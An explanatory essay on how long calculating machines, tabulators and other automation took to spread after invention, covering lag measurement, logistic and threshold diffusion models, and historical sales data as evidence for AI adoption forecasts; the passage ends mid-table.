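# How fast machines took over calculation, typesetting, translation and other mental tasks, and what that implies for AI forecasts

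## What counts as adoption, and how a lag is measured

For about 150 years machines have been taking over single steps of mental work. Calculating machines add columns of figures, automatic exchanges route telephone calls, spreadsheets recalculate budgets, and other machines set type or translate text. People often kept doing these steps by hand for years, sometimes decades, after a working machine existed. The length of that delay is useful evidence for forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), because an AI system that can do a job in a test still has to be adopted in the offices where people do that job today.

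A cognitive operation is one identifiable step of mental work, such as adding a column of figures, finding a free line for a telephone call or translating a sentence. Task-specific automation is a machine or program that performs one kind of cognitive operation and little else. A pocket calculator, for example, multiplies faster than any bookkeeper but cannot decide which figures belong in the accounts. A bookkeeper's job contains many operations, so a machine can take over one of them completely without eliminating the job.

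Economists call the spread of a technology its diffusion. *How do new technologies diffuse?*, a 2026 chapter from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, defines adoption as one person or organisation starting to use a technology, and diffusion as the pattern of adoption across all of them. In everyday use, "adoption" covers both, along with several other events that can happen decades apart.

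### When the clock starts

Four events are easy to confuse. Someone demonstrates a machine that can do the task. A manufacturer puts it on sale. Its price falls until an ordinary buyer pays less for the machine, including training and repairs, than for a person doing the same work. At some point, people use such machines for most of the work.

Historians of technology use a similar scheme of invention, innovation and diffusion, taken from the economist Joseph Schumpeter. Grubler (1997), in *Time for a Change*, illustrates it with nuclear power. Enrico Fermi's Chicago reactor showed that a controlled chain reaction was possible. Sixteen years later, in 1958, the Shippingport plant in Pennsylvania began to sell electricity, and some forty years after that, reactors supplied about 20% of US power. The first gap is within the 15 to 40 years that typically passed between invention and innovation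 in an analysis Grubler cites of several hundred major innovations. Schumpeter's scheme does not separately mark when the price becomes attractive, which especially matters for office machines because the alternative is a clerk with a known wage.

The measured lag can vary widely with the starting date. Suppose a laboratory demonstrates a machine that reads handwritten invoices in 1950. A manufacturer starts selling it in 1962, at a price equal to a dozen clerks' annual pay. In 1978 a cheaper version goes on sale for less than one clerk's annual pay, and by 1988 half of all firms that handle invoices own one. The lag to 50% of firms is 38 years from the demonstration, 26 years from the first sale and 10 years from the first affordable version. All three figures are correct, so a writer can make adoption look slow or fast by choosing which one to quote.

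A lag means little without a stated start date, and the right start date depends on what the lag is used for. A forecaster who has just watched a demonstration needs the lag measured from demonstration. Using the 10-year figure instead would predict adoption 28 years too early.

The measured lag for a real machine also depends on the start date chosen. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *Technology Diffusion*, a survey of the economic literature, date the personal computer (PC) from 1973. *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI*, a digest from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), counts from the first mass-market product, which it takes to be the IBM PC in 1981 for PCs and ChatGPT for generative AI. Counted that way, PCs took about 12 years to reach a level of use similar to generative AI's in August 2024, according to *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, from the St. Louis Fed,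 a regional bank of the US central bank. Counting from 1973 raises that to about 20 years. But a fair comparison has to start both technologies at the same kind of event, so generative AI would then need an earlier start date too, because its laboratory versions are older than ChatGPT.

### Arrival in a country

Studies that compare countries usually measure a different lag, the years between a technology's invention anywhere in the world and its first use in a given country. They call this the "adoption lag", but "arrival lag" is a safer name because the lag ends at first use, even if that is a single telegraph line. Comin and Mestieri estimate an average of 44 years across 25 technologies, and 16 years for the PC. The 44-year average doesn't reflect how many people in a country went on to use a technology, so it is not an estimate of how long a technology takes to become common.

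In the extreme case of ChatGPT, WIPO notes that people in virtually every country had tried it within days of its release in November 2022. Its arrival lag was therefore close to zero, although almost none of any country's work was done with it that week. A lag to X%, by contrast, is the number of years from a stated start date until X% of a stated population uses the technology.

### How many users, and how much use

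The phrase "uses the technology" hides a second difficulty. The extensive margin is how many people or firms use a technology at all. The intensive margin is how much those users use it, in hours, say, or as a share of their tasks. In the traditional statistics, Comin and Mestieri point out, a company counts as an adopter whether one of its workers has the tool or all of them do. Their example for separating the two is the payment card. Card transactions per head of population equal the fraction of people who have a card, multiplied by the average number of transactions per cardholder. The first factor can stop growing while the second goes on rising for years. (Some cross-country work uses the words differently: Comin and Mestieri, in *The Intensive Margin of Technology Adoption*, apply "extensive" to the date at which a country takes up a technology.)

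The two margins can be far apart, as a survey from South Korea shows. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, questioned 5,512 workers in May and June 2025. Of these, 63.5% had ever used generative AI for any purpose, 51.8% had used it for work, and 37.4% had used it in the previous week. Working time fell by an average of 3.8% among the last-week users. Suh and Oh report a saving of about 1.4% for the workforce as a whole (37.4% × 3.8%). The same survey can therefore put "AI adoption in Korea" at more than half of workers or, measured by time saved, at about 1.4% of working hours.

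### Shares of what?

Even when adoption means any use at all, the share of firms and the share of workers are different quantities. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve, Allen (2026) compared three American surveys from the end of 2025. About 18% of firms used AI, about 41% of the labour force used generative AI at work, and about 78% of the labour force worked at firms that used AI in some form.

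Most of the spread comes from differences in firm size. In Allen's figures, businesses with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms and employ 26.6% of workers, while those with 250 or more make up 0.9% of firms and employ 56.2%. If every one of these large firms bought a machine and no other firm did, the adoption rate would be 0.9% when counted by firm and 56.2% when firms were weighted by workforce. The actual gap is smaller but in the same direction, because the largest firms are the heaviest users of AI.

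Workers and their employers can also give different answers about the same office. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) compares surveys of firms and workers across Europe. In some groups, firms report high use while workers report low use, probably because the software runs in the background and employees never see it. The opposite pattern is less common and fits employees who use a chatbot on their own initiative. Telephone switching is an older example of unseen use, since a caller could depend on an automatic exchange every day without knowing that it existed.

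Adoption can also be measured across households or tasks. A household with one computer counts as an owner even if only one member uses it, and owning a computer at home doesn't show that anyone in the household uses one at work. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that at least one worker in five used generative AI in 80% of American occupations but in only 40% of job tasks. Using a tool for part of a job is much more common than using it for all of it.

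Sometimes a source does not give the number of potential adopters. A manufacturer's ledger gives the number of machines sold, but calculating a share also requires knowing how many offices could have bought one. The data behind *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of companies that use ChatGPT, have the same gap. They show what fraction of users belong to each job category, but not how many employees each category has, so they cannot show what share of engineers, for example, use the tool.

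The wording of a survey question can matter as much as any of this. Until October 2025 the US Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". In November it changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions", and measured use rose from about 10% to 17% of firms, though almost nothing had changed inside them, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). Surveys of typewriters or adding machines presumably had similar quirks, and few had an overlapping series that would let a historian see the jump.

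### The logistic curve and the takeover time

With the population and the start date fixed, the growth in users usually traces an S-curve: slow, then fast, then slow again, partly because people wait to see how a new machine works out for others. The standard formula for it is the logistic function:

share = K / (1 + exp(-k(t - t0)))

Here t is the date in years, and K is the ceiling, the share at which use levels off. K can be well below 100%, since some offices never have enough invoices to justify a machine. The midpoint t0 is the date when the share reaches half of K and is growing fastest in percentage points. The parameter k sets the steepness. While users are still few, their number grows at a rate of about k per year, so k = 0.3 means growth of roughly 35% a year.

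The takeover time is the number of years needed to go from 10% to 90% of the ceiling. It follows from the formula in a few lines. When the share is 10% of K, the denominator 1 + exp(-k(t - t0)) must equal 10, so the exponential equals 9 and t = t0 - ln(9)/k. When the share is 90% of K, the denominator equals 10/9, the exponential equals 1/9, and t = t0 + ln(9)/k. Subtracting the earlier date from the later one gives

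takeover time = 2 ln(9)/k = ln(81)/k, or about 4.4/k.

The takeover time does not depend on K or t0, so it measures only speed. Grubler uses the American canal network as a simple case. Its takeover time was 31 years, so k was about 0.14.

Two survey results are enough for a rough estimate if the ceiling is known. Suppose a machine went on sale in 1975, 20% of offices had it in 1990 and 60% in 1996, and use will level off at 80%. Rearranging the formula gives ln(share/(K - share)) = k(t - t0), a straight line in t. The left side is ln(20/60), or -1.10, in 1990 and ln(60/20), or +1.10, in 1996. The line rises by 2.20 in six years, so k is about 0.37 per year and the midpoint falls in 1993. The takeover time is 12 years, from 8% of offices (a tenth of the ceiling) in 1987 to 72% (nine-tenths) in 1999.

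The weak point of this method is the ceiling, K. The same two surveys give a takeover time of nearly 15 years if every office will eventually buy the machine, but only 8 if use will stop at 65%. Before the curve has begun to bend, the data fit both cases almost equally well, so a forecaster working on a young technology is mostly guessing at K.

The takeover time also leaves out the early years. On a logistic curve, the climb from 1% to 10% of the ceiling takes more than half as long as the climb from 10% to 90%, and it follows years with almost no users. In the example, the takeover time is 12 years, while the lag from first sale to 50% of offices is about 19. There is no lag to 90% of offices because use never reaches that level.

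The logistic formula suits counts of users better than amounts of use. In the national data that Comin and Mestieri review, which include how intensively technologies are used, the formula fits badly in 53% of 3,921 combinations of technology and country, often because the ceiling kept rising.

### Base rates

A base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened across a set of past cases, and the set is the reference class. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes a team he led in the 1970s that was writing a school textbook on judgment and decision making. The members guessed that they needed about two more years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The book took eight. Kahneman calls the close match a fluke. His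 argument is that the team's plan made no allowance for divorces, illnesses or trouble with the bureaucracy, whereas the other teams' results already included whatever had gone wrong for them. That is a reason to begin with the base rate and then adjust for what is special about the case at hand.

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, turned this into a procedure for construction projects. The planner picks a class of past projects that is large enough for statistics but still comparable to the new one. The planner then works out the distribution of their results and places the new project in it. For automation, the past cases are machines and programs, and the results are their lags. Flyvbjerg also names two weaknesses that are relevant to AI. A good class is harder to find for an unfamiliar technology, and precedent may fail to predict an outcome more extreme than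 any on record.

Philosophers also raise the reference class problem, which is that the probability of an event can change with how one classifies it. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that no major interpretation of probability avoids it. An AI program that does bookkeeping belongs with adding machines by its task, with spreadsheets by its form, and with internet services by how it reaches buyers, and each of those classes has its own history of lags.

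## Why capable machines spread slowly: three models

How well past delays in adoption predict future ones depends on what caused them. If offices bought adding machines late because few people had seen one at work, spreading the news faster would have shortened the delay. If the machines cost more than they saved, news would have made no difference, and a forecaster should watch the price. A machine may also save money only after its owner has rearranged the work around it, which can take years however cheap the machine becomes. Economists have modelled all three causes. Each can produce an S-shaped adoption curve, so telling them apart takes other evidence.

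### Contagion

In the contagion model, people adopt a machine after contact with someone who already uses it. Growth is slow at first because there are few users to learn from. It speeds up as users multiply and slows again when hardly anyone is left to persuade.

The American economist Edwin Mansfield applied this idea to firms in 1961. As Metcalfe explains in *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation* (2005), Mansfield started from the holdouts, the firms that had not yet bought, and asked what fraction of them would buy in the next interval. He let that fraction depend on the share of firms already using the machine, on its profitability and on the cost of installing it. In the simplest case the fraction is proportional to the share of current users, which gives

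growth in the share per year = k × share × (1 - share)

The solution is the logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%. With k = 0.4, about 2% of nonusers buy each year when 5% of firms are users, and about 20% do when half are.

Mansfield tested the model on twelve innovations in brewing, coal mining, steel and railroads. On average, half the firms in an industry had adopted an innovation five to ten years after its first use. *Innovation and Technical Change in the Railroad Industry* (Mansfield, 1965) later restated the result as an equation for the takeover time. The equation depends mainly on the payback period that firms normally required of an investment, divided by the payback period of the innovation. For a railroad innovation that costs 0.5% of a firm's assets, it gives a takeover time of a little over 20 years if the innovation pays for itself 1.5 times as fast as railroads required,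 and under 10 years if it pays for itself twice as fast. When the ratio is 1.5, the takeover time is about 14 years shorter in brewing than on the railroads. The equation fits the data almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.997, but the fit is weaker evidence than it seems because the equation uses six estimated numbers to describe only twelve innovations.

Mansfield's formula has a gap at the start. With no users there is nobody to learn from, and the share stays at zero forever. Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, filled the gap with a second source of buyers. In the Bass model, the chance that someone who has not yet bought will do so in a given year is roughly

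p + q × (share who have already bought)

The coefficient of innovation, p, measures how readily people buy without regard to other buyers, for example because of an advertisement. The coefficient of imitation, q, measures how strongly existing buyers influence others to buy. *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a set of course notes, gives average estimates of 0.0007 to 0.03 for p and 0.38 to 0.53 for q, so imitation usually accounts for most purchases. With p = 0.01 and q = 0.4, about 1% of potential buyers have the product after one year, 14% after five and half after nine. Without imitation (q = 0), only about 9% would have it after nine years, and sales would fall from launch onward. Bass checked the model against sales of eleven consumer durables and found that it predicted the size and date of peak sales well.

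Under the contagion model, an office surrounded by users of a machine should buy it earlier than an isolated office with the same workload and facing the same price. If isolated offices buy just as early, contagion does not explain the machine's spread.

### A falling price and a spread of office sizes

In the threshold model, each firm buys the machine once the yearly savings exceed the yearly cost. The model needs no contact between buyers, and everyone may know about the machine from the day it goes on sale. If the machine costs c per year and saves s per operation, it is worth buying for any office that performs more than c/s operations a year.

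Suppose a machine costs $300 a year, counting repairs, training and a year's share of the purchase price, and saves one cent per operation. The break-even point is 30,000 operations a year. An office with 50,000 operations gains $200 a year by buying, while one with 10,000 would lose $200. If the yearly cost falls to $150, the break-even point falls to 15,000, and every office with between 15,000 and 30,000 operations will now buy one, even though the machine works no better. A rise in clerks' wages has a similar effect because it raises the saving per operation.

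A falling price and offices of different sizes are enough for the model to produce a curve over time. In the example below, the median office performs 30,000 operations a year, and about two-thirds of offices perform between 15,000 and 60,000. Sizes follow a bell curve when measured in doublings. The yearly cost starts at $2,400 and halves every five years.

| Year | Yearly cost | Break-even operations per year | Offices for which the machine pays | Logistic curve with the same takeover time |
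|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2,400 | 240,000 | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 5 | $1,200 | 120,000 | 2.3% | 3.1% |
| 10 | $600 | 60,000 | 15.9% | 15.3% |
| 15 | $300 | 30,000 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 20 | $150 | 15,000 | 84.1% | 84.7% |
| 25 | $75 | 7,500 | 97.7% | 96.9% |
| 30 | $37.50 | 3,750 | 99.9% | 99.4% |

The price falls at a steady rate throughout. The share of buyers rises slowly at first because very large offices are rare, then quickly as the break-even point passes through the crowded middle, then slowly again among the few very small offices. The takeover time is 12.8 years, and it depends on two things:

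takeover time = 2.56 × spread of sizes (in doublings) × years for the cost to halve

Office sizes here vary by one doubling, and the price halves in five years. If office sizes varied by two doublings, or if the price fell half as fast, the takeover would take twice as long.

The cutoff can also move through the tasks inside one firm. In Esposito and Zhang's *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), a firm gives a task to an AI system when the combined cost of computing, human review and correction is no higher than the cost of having a person do it. If checking the machine's output takes 80% as long as doing the work by hand, the firm saves only a fifth of the wage even when computing is free.

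Mansfield's railroad data partly fit the threshold model. Across fourteen innovations, firms adopted sooner if they were larger and if the innovation was more profitable for them. Their growth, overall profits and managers' ages had no consistent effect. But if size alone determined when firms adopted, the same big firms would lead every time, and Mansfield found only a weak tendency for them to do so. Firms probably differ in how much of each operation they do, which total size measures only roughly.

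In the threshold model, adoption should stop when the price stops falling, provided wages and workloads also stay constant, whereas in the contagion model it would continue. Under the threshold model, a sudden price cut should also bring a sudden batch of buyers.

### Reorganising the work

Some machines save little until the work around them changes. The economic historian Paul David describes the classic case, the electric motor. In steam-powered factories, a large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Many owners at first replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts, so the factory ran much as before. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work instead of along a shaft, and could use lighter, single-storey buildings. Because some of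 these gains required a new building, owners whose old buildings were still sound had good reason to wait.

The first central power stations opened in 1881. According to *The Dynamo & the Computer* (David, 1990), electric motors supplied under 5% of the mechanical drive in American factories in 1899 and about half around 1920. They therefore took roughly 40 years from the opening of the first power stations to reach half of factory drive. Reorganisation cannot account for all of that time, since electricity was also getting cheaper and reaching more places.

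Complementary investment changes the forecast because it lengthens the time a machine takes to pay for itself. The machine in the earlier example costs $300 a year and saves $500 in an office with 50,000 operations. If the office must first spend $1,500 on new forms, new files and retraining, the net gain of $200 a year takes seven and a half years to repay that. Halving the machine's cost cuts the wait to a little over four years. Even a free machine would take three years to repay the $1,500, which by then is the main obstacle to adoption.

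Complementary investment also distorts productivity statistics. Suppose a firm with 100 employees sells $10 million of goods a year and moves ten employees to redesigning its procedures around new software. Sales fall to $9 million while hours stay the same, so measured productivity drops by 10%. The ten have built something valuable, but national accounts largely omit it. Later, when the new procedures raise sales to $12 million, the statistics show output rising sharply with little recorded investment to explain it. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson named their model in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) after this fall and rise in measured productivity.

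They applied it to American data and found a substantial effect for software and a smaller one for computer hardware. According to the 2018 version of their paper, correcting for the missing investment raised the level of total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) 11.3% above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. The gap was still widening decades after computers entered offices. These figures support the idea that firms spend heavily on reorganisation. They are weaker evidence that reorganisation delays purchases, because a firm can buy the computers first and spend the next ten years learning to use them.

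The clearest prediction is that a new firm should adopt earlier than an established firm of the same size, because it has no old layout to tear out and no staff to retrain. If old and new firms buy at the same time and benefit immediately, reorganisation was not the obstacle.

### Hybrid corn

Farming provided the first strong test of what determines how fast a technology spreads. In the 1930s, American seed companies began to sell hybrid corn, which was produced by crossing specially inbred lines and yielded about 15 to 20% more than ordinary corn. Its share of Iowa's corn acreage rose from 6% in 1935 to 90% in 1940. Other states took much longer, and many observers attributed the delay to the farmers.

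Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted a logistic curve to the adoption of hybrid seed in each of 31 states and 132 smaller districts. Each curve had a start date (when hybrids reached 10% of the ceiling), a steepness and a ceiling, and Griliches then looked for the causes of all three. The steepness was 1.02 in Iowa, 0.50 in Georgia and 0.34 in Tennessee, so the takeover times were about 4, 9 and 13 years.

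Much of the difference in start dates came from the supply of seed rather than from farmers' decisions. Breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each growing region, and good ones for the South appeared only in the mid-1940s. Seed companies went first to the areas with the most corn per square mile, where each salesman could sell the most. Measuring Georgia's lag from the first sales in Iowa would therefore include years when Georgia's farmers had no good hybrids to plant.

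The differences in steepness did reflect farmers' choices, and Griliches compared them with two measures of profit, the yield before hybrids and the acres of corn per farm. He used yield because a 20% gain is worth more bushels on better land. Together, the two measures explained 61 to 69% of the variation in speed, depending on the version of the calculation. In the version that fitted the districts best, conversion was about 36% faster where farms had twice the corn acreage and about 48% faster where the yield was twice as high.

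Sociologists at the time had emphasised education, status and personality. When Griliches added an index of living standards to the comparison of states, it had no statistically reliable effect. But poor farmers and poor corn land mostly occurred together, so the two explanations are hard to separate. Griliches's follow-up article, *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960), describes an exception on the dry western edge of the Corn Belt. Farmers there were not especially poor, but the land was bad for corn, and hybrids still spread slowly. Use levelled off at around 30 to 60% of the acreage because the seed was profitable only on the better or irrigated land. The threshold model predicts this kind of ceiling.

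The study shows that profit affected the speed of adoption, but not how. Higher profit could push more farms over a threshold, or it could make contagion faster, as in Mansfield's equation. Griliches's own explanation was partly about learning, since a large improvement is easier to notice than a small one. Iowa farmers usually planted only a fraction of their corn with hybrid seed the first time, so they seem to have been testing the claim for themselves. Forty years later, in *Introduction to "R&D and Productivity"*, Griliches (1998) wrote that he had been "not entirely happy" with a curve driven by time alone. In an appendix to his original thesis, he had tried making adoption depend directly on profitability, with better seed and lower prices driving the growth.

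### Why the curve cannot settle it

In the table above, the threshold model and the logistic curve never differ by more than about one percentage point. No survey of office machines was precise enough to detect that difference. Griliches had the same problem with hybrid corn. The S-curve from a bell-shaped distribution was almost identical to the logistic over the usual range of data, so he chose the logistic for convenience.

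A poor fit doesn't rule out contagion either. Metcalfe points out that contagion can produce a lopsided curve, because the machine, its price and the number of potential buyers all change while it spreads. Manufacturers may fall behind on orders. Makers of the older technology may also improve it in response, as builders of sailing ships did when steam arrived, which delays the point at which switching becomes worthwhile.

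Mansfield's result has a related weakness. The share of firms already using a machine nearly always rises over time. If the machine also improves or gets cheaper every year, a statistician who leaves that out will find that past adoption predicts new adoption, even if no firm pays attention to any other. The same doubt applies to Mansfield's data on diesel locomotives. Among 30 railroads, the average firm took nine years to go from 10% to 90% diesels, and firms that started later converted faster. The later firms may have learned from the earlier ones, or they may have bought better locomotives.

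Maps can mislead in the same way. Hybrid corn spread outward from Iowa and Illinois, as an infection would, but the density of corn also declined in every direction from there, so Griliches had trouble telling whether hybrids spread by contact or sellers went where the market was. Two exceptions helped. The key breeding work took place in Connecticut and New York, but large-scale sales began in the Corn Belt. One district in southeastern Pennsylvania, the densest corn market in its area, took up hybrids before any of its neighbours. Contact with neighbours cannot explain the seed companies' decisions in either case.

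Records of individual buyers are therefore more useful than a national adoption curve. Ideally, they would include each office's workload, the price it faced, when it bought, and whether it had an older system to replace. We could then check whether purchases stop when the price stops falling, whether busy offices buy before quiet ones, and whether new offices buy before old ones of the same size. Such records are rare for office machines. The records of AT&T's switchboards come close, and because one company controlled exchanges in many cities, imitation between rival buyers can explain little of the order in which those cities converted.

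## Mechanical and electronic calculation: business records and tool surveys

Historians of calculating machines have worked mainly from manufacturers' sales figures, price lists, advertisements and a handful of customers' archives. German surveys from 1979 onward also asked workers which tools they used. These sources are good enough to date most of the machines fairly well, estimate roughly how many people bought them, and test some explanations for why buyers waited.

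### The arithmometer

Charles Xavier Thomas de Colmar, the director of a French insurance company, patented the arithmometer in 1820. On the mature version, the user set a number with a row of sliders and turned a handle. Each turn added the number to the total on a row of dials, so five turns multiplied the number by five.

The arithmometer received some favourable reports in the early 1820s, then disappeared from public view for two decades. *Making the arithmometer count* (Johnston, 1997) dates sustained production from about 1850, while *The patent model of Thomas de Colmar’s Arithmomètre from the year 1820*, from the Arithmeum, a museum at the University of Bonn, dates it from around 1855. Thomas kept changing the design in the meantime. Users drove the 1820s machine by pulling a silk ribbon, and the part that carries tens from one column to the next had gone through at least five versions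 by the 1860s.

Sales were tiny, at about 1,500 machines in the 58 years after the patent. A French report of 1878, which Johnston cites, gives 500 machines up to 1865, then about 60 a year to 1870, 80 a year to 1875 and 100 a year to 1878.

In 1863 G.-A. Hirn, a civil engineer who had used an arithmometer since 1855, published an explanation for its low sales. People who saw it at work worried that it would break, that it would be hard to learn and that it would make them lazy at arithmetic. They always ended by asking the price, which usually put them off. Workmen built each machine by hand, and Hirn thought that a large workshop could halve the cost. Another engineer had estimated in 1854 that an order for 10,000 machines would bring the price down from 300 francs to under 100, but sales of 60 a year were far too low for anyone to place such an order.

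The fear of breakdowns was reasonable. Shady Characters (2023), a blog on the history of writing and calculation, quotes an American journal of 1872 on earlier calculators, whose answers "would bankrupt the most successful business man in two turns of the handle". Thomas's machine was much better, but it still needed a lot of care. The Prudential, a British insurer, used 24 arithmometers for its 1877 valuation of every policy it had sold, and in one month of that year 12 of its machines needed repairs. The company usually ran each calculation on two machines to catch errors, which reduced the saving. Even so, its secretary said that the valuation, which took 300 clerks six months and involved 4.6 million calculations, would have been impossible without the machines.

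The Prudential was a typical customer. In 1872 the London agent printed a list of 33 institutions that owned an arithmometer, and 17 of them were insurance offices. Most of the others, such as observatories and government departments, also had a lot of arithmetic to do, as the threshold model predicts.

Some evidence also suggests that buyers influenced one another. The engineer Henry Brunel bought an arithmometer for £12 in 1866, recommended it to friends, ordered machines for them and traced faults in the ones that jammed or gave wrong answers. Several of these friends appear on the 1872 list. But they were engineers who had heavy calculations to do themselves, so they might have bought the machine anyway.

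### Adding with keys

Two Americans replaced the sliders with keys in the 1880s. Dorr Felt built a prototype in a macaroni box in 1885, then patented the Comptometer and sold the first few in 1887. William Burroughs applied for a patent on an adding machine in 1885. According to Lemelson-MIT's *William Burroughs*, his company had made 50 machines by 1887 but recalled them because only Burroughs could operate them correctly. A later model failed in trials in 1890, and the version that sold came out in 1892.

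The Comptometer had a column of nine keys for each decimal place, and above each column a wheel marked with the digits 0 to 9. Pressing the 8 key turned that column's wheel eight steps. To add 46 and 38, the operator pressed 4 in the tens column and 6 in the units, then 3 and 8. The 8 turned the units wheel from 6 past 9 to 4. As the units wheel passed from 9 to 0, it moved the tens wheel one step in addition to the three from the 3 key, so the tens wheel went from 4 to 8 and the machine showed 84.

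The clerk still had to find the figures in the ledger, put them in the right columns and copy out the answer, because the Comptometer didn't print. Multiplication took some skill. To multiply 158 by 49, the operator held three fingers over the 1, 5 and 8 keys, pressed them nine times, moved one column to the left and pressed four times more. Felt's company ran schools around the world to teach this, according to Early Office Museum's *Key-Driven Calculating Machines*. The Burroughs machine was slower but printed every entry along with the total, so a bank had a list to check.

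Early Office Museum's *Adding and Listing Machines* gives Burroughs's worldwide sales, taken partly from the historian James Cortada. They rose from 286 machines in 1895 to 1,399 in 1900, 7,804 in 1905 and 15,763 in 1909, or about 33% a year. The Comptometer started earlier and grew more slowly. Felt's company made about 155 a year at first and about 570 a year from 1897 to 1903, and had sold 77,650 by 1920.

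*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus 2007) estimates that the industry as a whole produced 821 machines in the 1880s, 6,700 in the 1890s, 120,000 in the 1900s and 780,000 in the 1910s. The early figures are too low. The paper's running total for all calculating machines reaches only 690 in 1880, less than half the number of arithmometers in the French report. The later rise is so steep that an error of this size hardly affects it.

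### What a Burroughs was worth

Nordhaus also reproduces a speed test that Burroughs published in 1909. A clerk on $8 a week took nine minutes to list and add a long column of figures by hand and a minute and a half with the machine. The manufacturer had an incentive to pick a flattering example, but the numbers allow a rough break-even calculation.

In 1906 a Burroughs cost between $300 and $500, or roughly a year's pay for that clerk. At Nordhaus's annual rates of 10% of the price for interest and 10% for wear, a $400 machine cost $80 a year, excluding repairs. It saved five-sixths of the time spent adding, so it broke even if adding by hand took 12 weeks of a clerk's time a year, worth $96. At the 1892 price of $475, it broke even at about 14 weeks. Any busy bank must have had that much adding to do, so the machine was already worth buying for far more customers than the 286, at most,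 who bought one in 1895.

### Machines sold and machines in use

Sales figures are good evidence of timing and scale. They show that very few machines were sold before 1890 and that sales grew very fast after 1900. They are much weaker evidence of how many offices used a machine.

One problem is that large customers bought many machines each. A 1908 advertisement claimed that Marshall Field, a Chicago department store, had 395 Comptometers, which would be about one in forty of those sold by 1909. Burroughs machines were spread more evenly. The company claimed in 1906 to have 40,000 in use in more than 30,000 businesses.

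Sales records also don't show when machines break, go unused or are scrapped. Burroughs advertised over 750,000 machines in use in 1925 and made its millionth in 1926, so perhaps a quarter of its output had already gone out of use. Nor do the records distinguish replacements from sales to new users, so total sales can keep rising after most offices that want a machine have one.

Advertisements need checking too. In 1901 Burroughs advertised that over 8,000 of its machines were in use, but its recorded sales from 1895 through 1901 total only 6,424, and earlier sales were too small to make up the difference.

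The largest gap is the number of potential users. Wootton, in *The Comptometer and the Burroughs*, concludes that adding machines and calculators became essential in most American business offices between 1885 and 1915. This is a historian's judgment, not based on a count of offices. The share of workers who used the machines must have been much lower. The United States had about 42 million workers in 1920, and Nordhaus estimates that 910,000 calculating machines had ever been made by then. Even if all of them had been in America and still worked, there would have been one for every 46 workers.

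### Hollerith's tabulator

The quickest uptake of the period was by a single buyer, the Census Office, which put Herman Hollerith's electrical tabulator into full-scale use for the 1890 census, about a year after a government test. The machine counted punched cards, one for each person, and could not subtract, multiply or divide. In the 1889 test it processed 10,491 cards in five and a half hours.

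Clerks still had to punch a card for every resident. But no other office in the country had more than 60 million records to count in several ways, and a machine that only counted was enough for that job. Adoption also required only one customer's decision.

### The falling cost of computation

Nordhaus measured the cost of computing from the era of hand calculation to 2006. The unit is the amount of calculation a person does by hand in one second, and the table gives the cost of a million units in hours of a worker's pay.

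| Method or period | Hours of pay per million units |
|---|---|
| By hand | 278 |
| Machines of the late 19th century | 53 |
| 1900–1939 | 31 |
| 1940s | 3.2 |
| 1950s | 0.07 |
| 1960s | 0.003 |
| 1970s | 0.00004 |

Mechanical calculators cut the cost of calculation to about a ninth of the cost by hand over several decades. Between the machines of 1900–1939 and those of the 1970s, the cost fell by a factor of nearly 800,000. Nordhaus dates the break in the trend to about 1944, when relays and vacuum tubes began to replace gears. Coyle and Hampton (2023) show in *Twenty-first century progress in computing* that the cost kept falling into this century, though more slowly since the mid-2010s.

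The figures before 1945 are rough, and most of the later ones come from computers, not desk calculators. The figures also overstate what an office gained, because someone still had to key in the numbers. In a Tokyo contest in 1946, a champion abacus user added 50 numbers in 75 seconds on average, while the US Army's best operator in Japan took 120 seconds on an electric calculator. A faster mechanism would have made little difference, because the result depended so much on how fast the operators could enter the numbers.

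The new components did make calculators smaller and eventually very cheap. Electronic desk calculators went on sale in 1961 and pocket models around 1971. By the late 1970s, a simple pocket calculator cost an office worker less than a day's pay.

### What German workers used

Surveys of workers avoid most of the problems with sales figures because they count the people who use a tool. *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited* (DiNardo and Pischke, 1996) uses three West German surveys, each of about 20,000 employed people.

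| Tool used on the job | 1979 | 1985/86 | 1991/92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk or hand calculator | 19.5% | 35.7% | 44.1% |
| Pen or pencil | 54.9% | 53.4% | 65.6% |
| Telephone | 41.8% | 43.8% | 58.4% |

The 1979 question counted cash registers as calculators, so the 19.5% includes many shop assistants. Actual calculator use was lower that year and grew faster afterwards than the table suggests.

DiNardo and Pischke included pencils to make a point about wages. Workers who used a calculator earned 9 to 13% more than similar workers who didn't, but pencil users earned 11 to 13% more, so using either tool is probably just a sign of having a desk job. The pencil figures also help explain the rise in calculator use. Between the second and third surveys, calculator use rose by 24% and pencil use by 23%. Pencils are unlikely to have been spreading through German workplaces in the late 1980s, so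 either the questions changed, which DiNardo and Pischke say they did to some extent, or more people had desk jobs. There were 67 calculator users for every 100 pencil users in both surveys, compared with 36 in 1979, so calculators may have reached their ceiling among desk workers by the mid-1980s.

A logistic curve through the three calculator figures gives a takeover time of about 22 years if the ceiling is 50% of workers and about 31 years if it is 60%. Both times are probably too long because the cash registers inflate the first figure.

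### The lags

The table below shows the number of years from six start dates to two end points, which refer to different countries and populations. The first end point is 1915, by which time most American business offices relied on these machines, in Wootton's judgment. The second is 1985, when 36% of West German workers used a calculator.

| Start date | Years to most US business offices | Years to 36% of West German workers |
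|---|---|---|
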